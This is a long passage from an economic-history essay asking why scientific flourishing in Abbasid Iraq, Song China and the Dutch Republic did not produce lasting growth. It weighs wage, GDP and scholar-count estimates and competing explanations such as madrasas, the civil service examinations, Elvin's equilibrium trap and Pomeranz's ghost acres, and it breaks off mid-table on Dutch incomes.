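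Astronomers spent centuries repairing Ptolemy's model of the planets. Ptolemy had made planets move at a steady rate only as seen from a point away from the centre of their circles, and Ibn al-Haytham objected that no physical sphere could turn like that. Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, who ran an observatory at Maragha in north-western Iran from 1259, found a replacement. If a small circle rolls inside a circle twice its width, a point on the small circle moves back and forth along a straight line. Astronomers could use this device to reproduce the planets' uneven motion with only circles that turned steadily. Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus extended this work in the fourteenth century, and Copernicus later used very similar models.

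The three brothers known as the Banu Musa described about a hundred devices in ninth-century Baghdad. They used floats, siphons and valves to make jugs that poured different liquids in turn and fountains that changed shape by themselves. The mechanisms were excellent, but most served to entertain guests.

### Incomes in Iraq and Egypt

The main source on living standards is *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500* by Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), who calculated welfare ratios for unskilled town workers. They defined subsistence as a bare-bones diet for a family of four, mostly wheat with some beans and oil and very little meat.

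The Justinian Plague broke out in 541 and kept returning until the middle of the eighth century. The survivors earned more, as Italians did after the Black Death. In 760 an unskilled worker's wage was 2.07 times subsistence in Cairo and 1.90 times in Baghdad. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1220 they were 1.41 times subsistence in Cairo and 1.55 times in Baghdad.

Pamuk and Shatzmiller argue that high wages helped to start the Golden Age of Islam, the prosperous period centred on Iraq from the eighth to the tenth century. Better-paid people wanted meat, fruit and finer cloth. Farmers took up rice, sugar cane and cotton, craftsmen specialised, and more than a fifth of Iraq's people came to live in towns. Pamuk and Shatzmiller call parts of this account speculative. Their strongest evidence that farming became more productive is the size of the towns, which could not have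 grown so large without productive farms and long-distance trade. Higher productivity would also help to explain why wages fell less in Iraq than in Egypt, even though Iraq's population recovered sooner. They describe the episode as an efflorescence.

Pamuk and Shatzmiller also estimate income per person in 1990 dollars. For southern Iraq they get 890 to 990 dollars in 760, 770 to 860 in 1060 and 640 to 720 in 1220. Bare subsistence is about 275 dollars. These estimates are uncertain, partly because Pamuk and Shatzmiller calculate average income by multiplying wages by an assumed ratio, which they lower for Iraq after 1060. The wage itself fell by only 6 per cent between 1060 and 1220, so most of the 16 per cent fall in estimated income comes from that assumption. They also found fewer than a dozen unskilled wages for Baghdad from before 1000 and fewer than a dozen from after. Goldstone,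 in *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, warns that inferring national income from daily wages can mislead unless historians know who earned wages and how much of a family's income came from them.

The order of events matters more than the exact figures. On these estimates, income per person was highest around 760, before al-Khwarizmi, the Banu Musa or Ibn al-Haytham had written anything. Income per person then fell slowly while science flourished, although total output may still have grown because the population did.

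Egypt had a second chance at lasting growth after 1347, when the Black Death killed between a quarter and a third of its people. Wages rose again, but farming relied on canals that needed constant upkeep. The historian Stuart Borsch has suggested that there were too few labourers to maintain the canals, so they decayed and harvests suffered. In the 1780s, real wages in Cairo were no higher than at their fourteenth-century peak.

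### Counting the scientists

Historians have argued for more than two centuries about when science in the Islamic world declined, mostly by citing individual scholars. Chaney tried to count the scholars by combining a database of authors whose works are in modern libraries, 31 of the region's best-known biographical dictionaries, and a Spanish research database drawn from 248 dictionaries of scholars in Muslim Spain and its surroundings. This gave him 42,748 authors, of whom 31,888 died between 800 and 1500. He estimates that he has about 40 per cent of all authors who worked in the Islamic world in that period.

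Chaney identified scientists by searching the records for a list of words that indicate scientific activity, and used similar searches for other occupations. An author counts as a scientist regardless of his religion or the quality of his work. The number of scientists in the table below is Chaney's percentage of scientists multiplied by his number of authors.

| Century of death | Authors | Scientists (%) | Scientists (number) | Attached to a madrasa (%) | Bureaucrats (%) |
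|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 2,861 | 3.50 | 100 | 0.00 | 3.01 |
| 900s | 5,282 | 3.99 | 211 | 0.21 | 5.15 |
| 1000s | 6,540 | 2.97 | 194 | 0.34 | 8.18 |
| 1100s | 5,242 | 2.71 | 142 | 1.62 | 5.99 |
| 1200s | 5,437 | 2.96 | 161 | 2.91 | 3.31 |
| 1300s | 3,727 | 2.01 | 75 | 7.81 | 1.56 |
| 1400s | 2,799 | 1.43 | 40 | 7.22 | 0.86 |

Chaney's results differ slightly between tables. Another table implies 1.68 per cent for the 1400s, or about 47 scientists, which does not change the conclusion.

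Chaney dates the start of the decline to the eleventh century, but judging by the numbers, it seems to have happened in two steps. The share and number of scientists both fell by about a quarter between the 900s and the 1200s. Between the 1200s and the 1400s, the share halved and the number fell by three quarters. The evidence is better for the second, much larger step. In the modern library records alone, the fall only becomes statistically significant in the 1300s.

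Shares and counts can each mislead. Scientists' share of authors can fall because other kinds of writing grow, even if there are as many scientists as before, and the count can fall because fewer records survive. Suppose the sources contain 40 per cent of all authors from the 1200s but only 20 per cent from the 1400s. If the recorded count of scientists fell by three quarters, the true number would have fallen only by half, from about 400 to 200. The share would not be affected, as long as scientists were as likely as other authors to be recorded. That assumption may fail, since later compilers may have cared less about science. Chaney replies that the decline appears both in modern libraries and in dictionaries that Muslim scholars wrote centuries ago, and these are unlikely to share a bias.

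Surviving books have a further problem, because a manuscript lasts only if later generations want to keep or recopy it. Chaney checked about 196,000 modern library holdings and again found a clear fall in the share on science in the 1300s. In the 2016 version of the paper, he had already found a medieval decline using Harvard's library and a catalogue from seventeenth-century Istanbul. In the 2023 version, he used a historical catalogue to show that commentaries on earlier works rose from under 10 per cent of books before 1000 to over 30 per cent in the fifteenth century. He treats this as a sign that scholars were reproducing approved knowledge. But a commentary could contain the best science of its day. Al-Farisi explained the rainbow in a revision of Ibn al-Haytham's *Optics*, and al-Tusi presented his device in an edition of Ptolemy.

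### Did science decline?

The historian George Saliba rejects what he calls the classical narrative, in which Muslims borrowed Greek science, improved it a little and then let religion stifle it. In *Re-Evaluating the Development of the Islamic Sciences*, a review of this debate, Lucas (2024) traces the idea of decline to Adam Smith and shows that its early advocates offered no compelling evidence. Saliba points out that some of the most original Arabic astronomy came after the supposed collapse, including the work of al-Tusi and Ibn al-Shatir. Lucas adds Ali Qushji (died 1474) and Shams al-Din al-Khafri (active around 1525). In medicine, Ibn al-Nafis (died 1288) described how blood passes through the lungs. Saliba would place any decline in the sixteenth century or later, and he sees it mainly as Europe pulling ahead.

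Sonja Brentjes, who studies how people taught and learned the sciences in Islamic societies, disputes the idea that madrasas, endowed colleges of religious law, drove out science. She gives examples of scientific work that continued after madrasas spread. Both historians can also point to the many later manuscripts that nobody has yet studied.

Their examples refute the claim that original science stopped around 1100, but they cannot rule out a fall in the number of scientists, because even a century with only forty may include several brilliant ones. Chaney's count treats Ibn al-Shatir the same as the author of a forgotten almanac, so it is a poor measure of how good the best work was. A reasonable reading is that fewer people did science after 1300, while astronomy in particular stayed strong for another two centuries.

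The share of scientists in Chaney's data who were also religious authorities rose from about 7 per cent before 1000 to about 60 per cent in the 1400s. Chaney thinks this shows that religious leaders increasingly confined science to purposes they approved of. *Arabic Science in Decline* (2022), a University of Chicago master's thesis that counts manuscripts, also finds a decline but interprets the change more favourably, as religious scholars accepting science and absorbing it into their own learning. Ibn al-Shatir fits this interpretation well, as he was the timekeeper for prayers at the great mosque of Damascus.

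### Madrasas and Mongols

Chaney's explanation is that career incentives changed. From the eleventh century, rulers in the east relied less on secular officials and more on religious scholars, and they and other donors founded madrasas. This gave ambitious young men reason to study law instead of geometry. Yousefi's account supports the idea that money mattered more than prohibition. Madrasa endowments did not pay for teaching the Greek sciences, but the libraries held books on them, which students could read alone or with a private teacher.

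The timing only partly fits this explanation. Madrasa scholars became much more common in the 1300s, when the number of scientists dropped most. But the share of bureaucrats, who are supposed to have been the patrons of science, rose from 5 to 8 per cent between the 900s and the 1000s, while the share of scientists was already falling. Officials may have had less to spend. Campopiano (2012), in *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq from the Arab Conquest*, notes that Iraq's tax revenue, on which the state depended heavily, fell significantly between the Arab conquest and 945.

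Chaney's strongest test compares when the decline began in different regions. Madrasas spread from east to west and reached Muslim Spain only in the fourteenth century. If they caused the decline, it should have started later in the west, and it did. In the east, the share of scientists fell from 5 per cent before 1000 to 3.5 per cent in the 1000s and about 2 per cent in the 1400s, while in North Africa and Spain it did not clearly fall until the 1400s. Across 80 cities, Chaney also found that the share of scientists fell after a city's first madrasa opened, with no significant trend before.

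The evidence for the west is thin. The final western figure of 0.5 per cent appears to represent a single scientist among roughly 200 authors. At the earlier share, there would have been five or six. In that final period, madrasa scholars still made up less than 1 per cent of western authors, and Christian kingdoms were conquering the last of Muslim Spain. The difference between east and west is also only weakly significant. If the two regions had followed the same course, a gap this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time.

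The older explanation for the decline of science is the Mongol invasion, which destroyed much of Iran and led to the sack of Baghdad in 1258. Chaney objects that science in the east had begun to decline more than a century earlier. The Mongols were also not hostile to science. Hulagu, who sacked Baghdad, founded al-Tusi's observatory at Maragha the following year, and Yousefi calls its religious endowment an exception to the usual practice. But the earlier decline was small. The large one came after 1300, and the Mongol invasion and the Black Death both came shortly before or during it. Chaney accepts that the Mongols may have made matters worse. His rough indicator of economic activity, the number of authors who died each year, fell by about a third outside the west between the 1200s and the 1400s. The Chicago thesis expresses doubt that either invasion or plague was responsible, but these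 explanations remain most plausible for the large decline.

### Why incomes did not rise while science flourished

None of this explains the lack of lasting growth. Chaney's records contain about 700 scientists between 900 and 1300, yet incomes in Iraq and Egypt drifted down over those four centuries, before the number of scientists collapsed.

Most scientific work in the medieval Islamic world was not aimed at production. Patrons paid for horoscopes, medicine, tax calculations and clever fountains, and astronomers calculated prayer times for mosques. Scholars contributed little to the improvements that did raise output, such as new crops and better irrigation, so the exchange between theory and craft that Mokyr considers essential was weak.

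Even when scientists worked on a practical problem, they could lack other inputs needed to solve it. Ibn al-Haytham's medieval biographers say that the caliph al-Hakim, who died in 1021, brought him to Egypt to control the flooding of the Nile. He surveyed the river, found a suitable gorge near Aswan, and concluded that nobody at the time had the skill or techniques to build a dam there. The biographers wrote two centuries later and embellished the story, but the difficulty it describes is believable, and better geometry would not have overcome it without better construction.

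In *The Long Divergence* (2011), the economist Timur Kuran argues that Islamic law served medieval merchants well but held back economic growth by keeping their businesses small. A partnership ended when any partner died. If each partner has a 3 per cent chance of dying in a given year, a partnership of two has a 74 per cent chance of lasting five years, but a partnership of ten has only a 22 per cent chance. Inheritance rules made this worse, because at least two thirds of an estate went in fixed shares to specified relatives, any of whom could ask for their money. Merchants therefore chose few partners and short ventures, and had little need for the accounting methods and tradable shares that large European companies later developed.

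Kuran's thesis cannot explain the end of the Golden Age, since Baghdad had prospered under the same rules. It might explain why no larger firms grew out of that prosperity. But Britain's early cotton mills mostly belonged to families or small partnerships too, and Parliament restricted joint-stock companies from 1720 to 1825. Large companies mattered more for nineteenth-century railways and banks than for the start of industrial growth.

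Bas van Bavel thinks markets in Iraq undermined themselves. According to a review of his book *The Invisible Hand*, the people who owned most of the land and capital gained political power and used it to dominate the markets that had made them rich. This would explain economic decline without invoking religion or invaders, but not why science had contributed so little beforehand.

Slow communication is another possible explanation. Scholars copied books by hand, as they had in Alexandria, and even a work as important as the *Optics* reached few readers in its first century. European printers began using movable type in the 1450s, but the first Ottoman press for books in Arabic script, run by Ibrahim Müteferrika in Istanbul, published its first book in 1729. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that sultans delayed printing because they relied on religious scholars to legitimize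 their rule and did not want to threaten those scholars' control over learning. Others think there were too few buyers. Müteferrika printed only seventeen works, and many copies went unsold.

The late adoption of printing cannot have caused a decline that was well under way by 1400, but it could have made recovery harder. It may also help explain why European astronomers moved ahead so quickly after 1500, when they were still learning from Arabic models.

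## Song China and the Needham question

Chinese printers were producing books in quantity by the tenth century, so slow copying by hand cannot explain why growth failed to last in China. The Song dynasty reunited most of the country from 960. In 1127 it lost the north, including its capital, Kaifeng, to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria. It survived in the south until the Mongols conquered it in 1279. Historians call the period before 1127 the Northern Song.

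Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist, took up Chinese history in the late 1930s and spent the rest of his life documenting Chinese science and technology. He came to ask why China had been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it no longer was, two questions that the economist Justin Yifu Lin sets out in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995). Needham took modern science to mean "the mathematization of hypotheses about Nature", in a passage that the historian Nathan Sivin quotes in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China* (1982).

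Needham's own answer was that China had too many officials and too few powerful merchants. The state needed a large bureaucracy to maintain its irrigation works. Scholar-officials helped science at first, but they gave merchants and their values low status. As a result, nobody combined the techniques of the best craftsmen with the mathematics of the scholars. In Europe, merchants gained power as the feudal aristocracy decayed, and Needham thought that capitalism and modern science grew out of this change.

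Lin replies that Chinese merchants were better off than their legal status suggests. Gentry families owned many of the large businesses, and from 1451 a rich man could buy an office or even an academic degree. These purchases partly support Needham, though, because merchants would probably not have paid to become officials if trade had carried the same prestige. R. Bin Wong adds in *Useful Knowledge and Economic Change* that Needham had never researched Chinese politics as he had Chinese science, and took his political views of China from ideas common among intellectuals of his time.

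### Clocks, compasses and printed books

Around 1090 the official Su Song built an astronomical clock in Kaifeng, in a tower about twelve metres high. Water ran at a steady rate into a scoop on the rim of a large wheel. Each time a scoop filled, its weight tripped a lever, and the wheel moved forward by one scoop, then stopped. The wheel drove an instrument for observing the stars, a celestial globe and a set of figures that announced the hours. The Jurchen took the clock after capturing the city, and later Song craftsmen failed to reproduce it.

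Shen Kuo, another official, described many kinds of observations in his *Dream Pool Essays* of about 1088. He noted that a magnetised needle points slightly to one side of true south. He watched the pole star through a sighting tube every night for three months and drew more than two hundred diagrams to find out how far it is from the true pole. He argued that the moon is a ball lit by the sun, and compared it to a ball with powder on one half, which looks like a crescent from the side. He also recorded how the craftsman Bi Sheng had printed with movable clay type in the 1040s. Merchants in Sichuan had begun to issue paper notes to replace the heavy iron coins used there, and the government took over the business in the 1020s.

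On the working test of scientific method, Song scholars do best on measurement. They also experimented, and Needham believed that the Chinese had done so more systematically than the Greeks or medieval Europeans. They were weaker on explicit theory. Chinese astronomers mostly predicted planetary positions with numerical procedures, without a geometrical model of how planets move. Shen did have a theory of the moon's phases, but he published it among hundreds of short notes on subjects from music to medicine, not as a system that others could extend.

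Criticism was possible, but it was fragile because the state controlled astronomy. The court kept two observatories so it could compare their reports each night. According to Shen, the two staffs had copied from each other for years.

Printing, gunpowder and paper money owed little to theory. Song China therefore differs from Alexandria and Baghdad, where theory was strong but had little connection with production. China had very good craftsmen, and some of its best scholars were administrators who dealt with canals, weapons and mines. Lasting growth still did not begin there, which suggests that craft skill and practical officials were not enough to start it.

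### Smelting iron with coal and coke

A blast furnace needs fuel that burns hot and removes oxygen from the ore. Charcoal does both, but a forest can supply only so much each year. Coal is far more plentiful, but it contains sulphur, which makes iron brittle. Baking the coal first turns it into coke, which burns more cleanly.

Song ironmasters used these fuels about six centuries before Abraham Darby first smelted iron successfully with coke in England in 1709. Donald Wagner (2001) assembles the evidence in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*. The poet Su Shi, who governed the northern prefecture of Xuzhou, wrote about the discovery of coal there in the winter of 1078 to 1079. He described a shortage of firewood in the city, a foul-smelling blast and glowing metal. Many iron objects of the period contain a lot of sulphur. Radiocarbon dating of three cast-iron objects gave ages of 11,540 to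 13,840 years, which is impossible for cast iron. Coal is so old that it has no radiocarbon left, so iron that took up carbon from coal appears much older than it is. Chinese researchers calculated that the fuel was about 70% coal and 30% charcoal.

The radiocarbon tests do not show which furnace burned the coal, because founders remelted the iron before casting it. But blast furnaces used much more fuel than remelting furnaces, so their operators had more reason to switch to coal. Two Song texts also mention coke in connection with smelting.

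The new fuel had limited uses. Wrought iron, which smiths hammer into shape, is nearly useless if it contains even 0.1 per cent sulphur. Adding more limestone removes the sulphur, but only in a hotter furnace with a stronger blast. Wagner thinks Song water-wheels were probably too weak to provide that blast, though he calls this a guess. If so, iron smelted with coke was good only for castings such as pots, salt pans and coins. Darby's firm had the same problem, and solved it only after installing a steam engine to increase its water power. The Chinese had made the difficult discovery but probably lacked the cheap power needed to extend it to the rest of the industry.

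### Where the figure of 125,000 tons comes from

The best-known statistic about the Song economy is that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching website, gives this figure as a fact and calls it a sixfold increase since 800. No Song official recorded any such total. The historian Robert Hartwell calculated it from tax records, and he explained the method in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962), where he reached a lower figure:

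1. He took two lists of iron that the state had received. One covers officially supervised works in 1078. The other records a "mountain and marsh tax" from some time between 1059 and 1077.
2. In one southern region, the list for supervised works shows a third of a ton, while the tax list shows more than 203 tons. Hartwell concluded that the lists cover different parts of the industry, so he could add them together.
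3. He assumed that the state took a tenth of output, and multiplied the receipts by ten.
4. Some works appear in the records without a figure. He gave each the average output of its type, such as 1,300 tons for a "smelter", which added 2,166 tons.

This gave about 38,000 tons from supervised works and 37,000 tons from private ones, or 75,000 tons in total. Hartwell added that untaxed output, from army workshops, shipyards and illegal furnaces, "might have equaled" this total. Doubling it gives 150,000 tons, the number Lin uses.

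Hartwell's later article, *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* (1966), put output at 90,400 tons for the years 1064 to 1067. His estimate for one district near Xuzhou shows how much depended on his assumptions. The tax receipts implied 2,002 tons a year, which Hartwell thought was too low because mints alone would soon need more than twice as much. He instead used the size of Song furnaces and the output of Chinese miners and furnacemen in the early twentieth century to estimate what each of the district's 36 smelters could produce. This gave 14,280 tons, about seven times the tax figure.

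Wagner finds 125,000 tons believable but calls Hartwell's method "seriously flawed". The supervised works delivered about 3,300 tonnes to the state. If that was a tenth of their output, they produced 33,000 tonnes. But Kent Deng's *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China* (2013) describes a scheme under which the state took a fifth, which would mean they produced only 16,500 tonnes. Deng reports other historians' estimates of total output that range from 10,000 to about 70,000 tonnes. He also notes that Wagner later judged Hartwell's figure to be of the right order of magnitude.

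The range is too wide to support any claim about how fast the industry grew. It is also unclear whether the industry shrank afterwards. Hartwell found that Wu'an, a northern district that had produced 12,812 tons in 1078, was making no iron by the eighteenth century. Yet *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* reports Wagner's judgement that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700. Song iron production was impressive, but the evidence does not show that an industrial revolution began and was then cut short.

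### Incomes from the Song to the Qing

The iron industry was in any case a tiny part of the economy. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li published the main estimates of China's national income, covering 980 to 1840, in 2018. They started from the output of each sector in 1840 and worked backwards using data on land, harvests, population, salt, metals and government.

In *China's GDP* (2021), Peter Solar found a serious error in the estimates of government activity. They implied that the state accounted for over 35 per cent of the economy in the early Ming dynasty (1368–1644), whereas European states in peacetime rarely spent more than 10 per cent. The early Ming army had at most 1.8 million soldiers among some 14 million adult men, and soldiers earned about as much as day labourers. Many also grew their own food, which the original estimates may have counted twice. When Solar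 replaced the government series with simpler assumptions, estimated Ming incomes fell by 15 to 25 per cent, while the Song peak hardly changed.

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, accepted the criticism. Their Ming data had included the spending of the royal family and the palace. Correcting this and making some smaller changes lowered their estimates of income per person by an average of 2.6 per cent for the Northern Song, 13.8 per cent for the Ming and 2.3 per cent for the Qing dynasty that followed. The table converts their revised index into 1990 dollars, using their figure of 600 dollars for 1840, and compares farm output per person with its level in 1020.

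| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | Farm output per person (1020 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 37 | 830 | 78 |
| 1000 | 39 | 866 | 82 |
| 1020 | 49 | 1,018 | 100 |
| 1050 | 64 | 974 | 96 |
| 1080 | 94 | 868 | 84 |
| 1120 | 125 | 733 | 69 |
| 1400 | 72 | 766 | 67 |
| 1600 | 160 | 794 | 71 |
| 1700 | 138 | 1,031 | 94 |
| 1840 | 412 | 600 | 53 |

On these figures, income per person rose by 23 per cent between 980 and 1020, or about half a per cent a year. It then fell for a century while the population grew two and a half times. The economy as a whole kept growing, but by 1120 the average person was poorer than in 980. Incomes were already falling when Shen Kuo wrote and Su Song built his clock. Incomes in Iraq had similarly peaked before the best Arabic science.

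The peak may be partly an illusion. Farm output supposedly rose by 54 per cent in the twenty years after 1000. New rice varieties and newly cleared land could explain some of that, but so could officials getting better at registering fields. Solar shows that more than 92 per cent of the national income estimate depends on population and on the area of farmland multiplied by average yields. Iron output determines less than half a per cent, so a tenfold error in Hartwell's figure would barely change the estimate. The estimates for textiles and most other manufactures follow population, so they could not show any rise in output per worker in these industries.

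The rise around 1700 is also in doubt. Solar points out that Broadberry and colleagues use a low population estimate for that year, and that the peak disappears with the highest of the main alternatives. The date of the Great Divergence depends on this. Broadberry and colleagues think China's richest region kept up with Europe's richest country until about 1700, but without the peak, the Chinese region may have begun to fall behind in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Patrick O'Brien (2018), in *Cosmographies for the Discovery, Development and Diffusion of Useful and Reliable Knowledge*, considers the Asian sources too poor to date the divergence statistically.

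National averages also hide large differences within China. *Regional variation of GDP per head within China* (Broadberry and Guan, 2022) estimates that income per person around Kaifeng was 2.1 times the national average in about 1080. The region had 1.41 million people, roughly the population of England at the time. It had 65 per cent more farmland per person than China as a whole, and 37.4 per cent of its people lived in towns, against 12 per cent nationally. Broadberry and Guan assume that harvests per field were the same as elsewhere and that non-farm output rises in line with the urban share, and they weight farming at 67 per cent and everything else at 33 per cent. On these assumptions, income per person was about 1,850 dollars, as high as any European country reached before 1700.

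They call this estimate more speculative than their later ones, and its main weakness is that it uses towns to measure production. Kaifeng was the capital, full of soldiers, officials and suppliers who lived on taxes from the rest of the empire. Its size therefore reflects how much tax the government could collect as well as how much its people produced. Still, even half the estimated lead would make Kaifeng rich for its time, so poverty throughout China does not explain why it failed to industrialise.

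### Lin's lottery and the examinations

Lin answers both of Needham's questions with one model of invention. In the model, every attempt to do something in a new way is a random draw from a range of possible results, and an invention is a draw that beats the best existing technique. Before modern science, most attempts happened by accident during daily work. A farmer who tried a different way of ploughing could make one attempt a season, at almost no cost. A country with more farmers and craftsmen therefore made more attempts. China had about twice as many people as Europe until around 1300, which explains its early lead under this model.

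The same model predicts a slowdown. If every attempt is a draw from the same range, the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far. A thousand attempts produce seven or eight improvements on average, counting the first attempt, and a million produce only about fourteen. A larger population therefore adds less and less unless something changes the range. In Song China, the move from northern wheat and millet to southern rice did this for a time, because rice-growing methods had much more room for improvement. In Europe after the seventeenth century, science kept changing the range, and an experimenter could make as many attempts in a year as thousands of farmers made in their lifetimes.

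A count of farm tools by the economist Kang Chao fits this well. Of 68 major implements that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times, 35 date from 961 to 1279 and only four from 1369 to 1644, although the population had grown. But the model explains the timing of Europe's lead less well. By Lin's own account, science did not play a clear role in invention until the mid-nineteenth century, and Britain had moved ahead before then.

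Lin argues that Chinese scholars did not develop modern science because of the civil service examinations. Government service was the best career in China, and from the Song onwards examinations were the way into it. Candidates had to memorise classics totalling 431,286 characters, which took six years at 200 characters a day. They then read commentaries several times as long and practised writing poems and essays. Those who passed were busy with official duties and promotion. Gifted people therefore had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods.

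This is plausible as an account of incentives, and it resembles Chaney's argument about madrasas. However, Su Song and Shen Kuo had both passed the highest examination, and their official posts gave them the money, instruments and staff for their work. Wong adds that the examinations sometimes included technical questions, such as ones on water control, and that Chinese officials needed more technical competence than European ones. Lin's argument would be stronger if anyone had shown with a count that scientific work declined as more people prepared for the examinations, as Chaney tried to do for madrasas.

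### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

The historian Mark Elvin thinks that China had plenty of inventive talent but too little use for labour-saving machines. In the thirteenth century, the Chinese had a water-powered machine for spinning hemp that was as advanced as anything in Europe until about 1700. Elvin argues that it was not developed further because high farm yields fed a growing population, which eventually filled the available land. Labour became cheap while land, fuel and materials became expensive, so labour-saving machines were no longer profitable. Farmers already used the best traditional methods, and most of the harvest went to feeding people, which left little to invest. Elvin calls this a high-level equilibrium trap because the economy was productive but could not advance further without technology from outside.

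Lin tests the idea with estimates of farmland per person. There were 5.5 *mu* per person around 1100 (a *mu* is roughly a fifteenth of a hectare), and 8.7 in the 1390s, after wars and epidemics had halved the population. The figure was high again in the mid-seventeenth century, at 7.9. If scarce labour encouraged labour-saving inventions, they should have become more common in both later periods, but they became rarer.

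He also doubts that labour was ever plentiful. Where farmers grew two crops a year, they had to harvest one and plant the other within a few weeks. A survey in the 1920s found that farm workers averaged only six weeks a year without field work. An estimate for 1933 suggests that 31 per cent of national income was available for investment after essential needs.

The test of land per person is the best of these, but the same disasters that left survivors with more land also broke up markets and killed skilled craftsmen, which could have hidden any effect of scarce labour. The figure for 1933 comes from an economy that already had railways and factories, so it shows little about the fifteenth century. Lin's reasoning does refute the strict version of the trap, in which cheap labour removes all demand for machines, because a manufacturer trying to lower his total costs gains as much from saving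 on materials as from saving the same amount on wages. But a weaker version survives, since machines that mainly save labour are worth less where wages are low. The fall in farm output per person after 1020 is also what population pressure would produce.

### Coal, colonies and competing states

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the Yangzi delta and England were similarly advanced until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land for food, fibre and fuel. England escaped this shortage because it had coal near its industrial centres and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Producing these imports or their substitutes at home would have required extra land, which Pomeranz calls ghost acres. The Yangzi delta was far from China's main coalfields, and other Chinese regions increasingly kept their own raw materials.

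O'Brien objects that most of the land, food, minerals and energy behind early British industrialisation came from within Britain. The Qing empire was also expanding, and it had underused land and accessible coal. Wong, who largely shares Pomeranz's view that the divergence came late, thinks the differences in access to new land were "clearly not sufficient and perhaps not even necessary" to explain the size of the gap.

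The Northern Song capital was within reach of coal and iron ore, its furnaces burned coal, and the city was a huge market for metal goods. Incomes nevertheless fell, so cheap coal was not enough to start lasting growth, though it may still have been necessary. Pomeranz's argument about location applies mainly to later centuries, when the economic centre had moved south, away from the coal.

Other historians blame political unity. According to Lin, Wen-yuan Qian argues that every premodern society was intolerant, but in Europe rival states and churches gave people with new ideas somewhere to go, whereas in China a single government enforced one official philosophy. Lin's counterexample is Wang Yangming (1472 to 1529), who taught that all people are equal and that intuition matters more than the study of texts. The court banned his teaching three times, but his followers founded hundreds of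 academies. This shows that the state could not suppress ideas completely, but a new physics might not have spread as easily as a moral philosophy, particularly in astronomy, which mattered to the emperor's legitimacy.

Song China fits Qian's argument poorly, because it was not the only state in its region. It competed for three centuries with the Khitan, the Tangut, the Jurchen and finally the Mongols, and it was very inventive during this period. Competition may have encouraged invention, especially of weapons. But these rivals were strong enough to conquer China, whereas no European state held all of Europe for long.

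The Song dynasty was bad at war despite its technology. Its founder had taken power in a military coup and feared another, so he separated commanders from their troops. Deng cites a count in which the Song won only one of 81 battles with the Khitan. The Jurchen captured two emperors, and the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century did far more damage.

War explains the loss of Kaifeng and probably of much northern industry, but not the fall in income per person after 1020, which began a century before the Jurchen came. Invention did not stop at once either. The water-powered spinning machine dates from after the loss of the north, and Wagner describes an ironworking region under the Jurchen with more than fifty smelting sites. But war made recovery harder and may have destroyed skills that China needed later.

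### Is Needham's question badly posed?

Sivin thought historians should stop asking why China had no scientific revolution. In his summary of the essay, reprinted by China Digital Times, he writes that historical research cannot answer this question. Wong's objection is close to Goldstone's warning about explanations that start from the known outcome. People have variously named universities, glass lenses and mechanical clocks as the thing China lacked, but no one can show that the European route was the only possible one. Chinese craftsmen were capable of making clocks, for example, and by the eighteenth century were making and repairing European-style ones in Suzhou and Guangzhou.

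The objection is a good one against Needham's question about science. It is weaker against the economic question, because the end of a boom is an actual event, and historians can compare its dates with those of possible causes.

Sivin also claimed that China had a scientific revolution in the eighteenth century, by the criteria that historians of science normally use. Jesuit missionaries had brought European astronomy to China, and Chinese astronomers replaced their numerical procedures with geometrical models and changed their idea of what an astronomical explanation should be. Sivin concluded that it is a mistake to expect a scientific revolution to transform society. If he is right, China gained the mathematical theory that Song science had lacked, yet income per person fell by more than two fifths between 1700 and 1840, according to estimates by Broadberry and colleagues. But this revolution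 was mostly limited to astronomy and involved a small number of scholars. Many of them used the new methods to recover the meaning of ancient Chinese astronomical texts, and few had any connection with the people who smelted iron or spun cotton.

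## The Dutch Republic, 1580 to 1800

Of the five cases, the Dutch Republic is the hardest to explain by a single missing input. Seven northern provinces of the Low Countries broke away from Philip II of Spain around 1580, and their republic lasted until 1795. Holland, the province that includes Amsterdam, had the most people and the highest incomes.

Dutch science was among the best in Europe, and theory, measurement and outside criticism were all present. Simon Stevin, an engineer for the republic's army, worked out how much force holds a weight on a slope. Christiaan Huygens built the first pendulum clock in 1656 and recognised that Saturn has a ring. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, made tiny, powerful lenses and in the 1670s became the first person to see bacteria. He reported them to the Royal Society in London, whose members doubted him until Robert Hooke repeated the observation.

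The Dutch Republic also had most of the other things that historians have found missing elsewhere. Dutch printers published books that were banned in other countries, including Galileo's last great work, which came out in Leiden in 1638. Interest rates were low, wages were high, and merchants traded from the Baltic to Java, but growth still levelled off.

### Income per person in Holland

Historians know more about Holland's income before 1800 than about almost any other place's. *The character of growth before ‘modern economic growth’* (van Zanden and van Leeuwen, 2011) uses tax yields, shipping tolls and company accounts to estimate the output of 27 branches of the economy for every year from 1510 to 1807. Yearly records cover only 35 per cent of the economy before 1580 and 55 to 60 per cent afterwards. The margin of error for total output is 11 or 12 per cent from 1510 to 1650 and 4 to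 7 per cent after that. The estimates for 1347 to 1510 are based on little besides tithes and town populations, and their margin of error is 20 to 40 per cent.

By one estimate, income per person roughly doubled between 1347 and 1807, growing by an average of 0.19 per cent a year, but the growth was very uneven. Income almost halved between 1566 and 1573, at the start of the revolt, then grew quickly until the 1620s. It stagnated or fell for most of the next hundred years, and passed its old peak in the 1760s and 1770s.

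Goldstone prefers figures for the whole country because Holland was only one province, with fewer than 800,000 people in 1750. The table gives his figures, with the average growth rate since the previous date.

| Year | Income per person, Netherlands (1990 dollars) | Growth per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1350 | 674 | |
| 1400 | 958 | 0.71 |
| 1450 | 1,102 | 0.28 |
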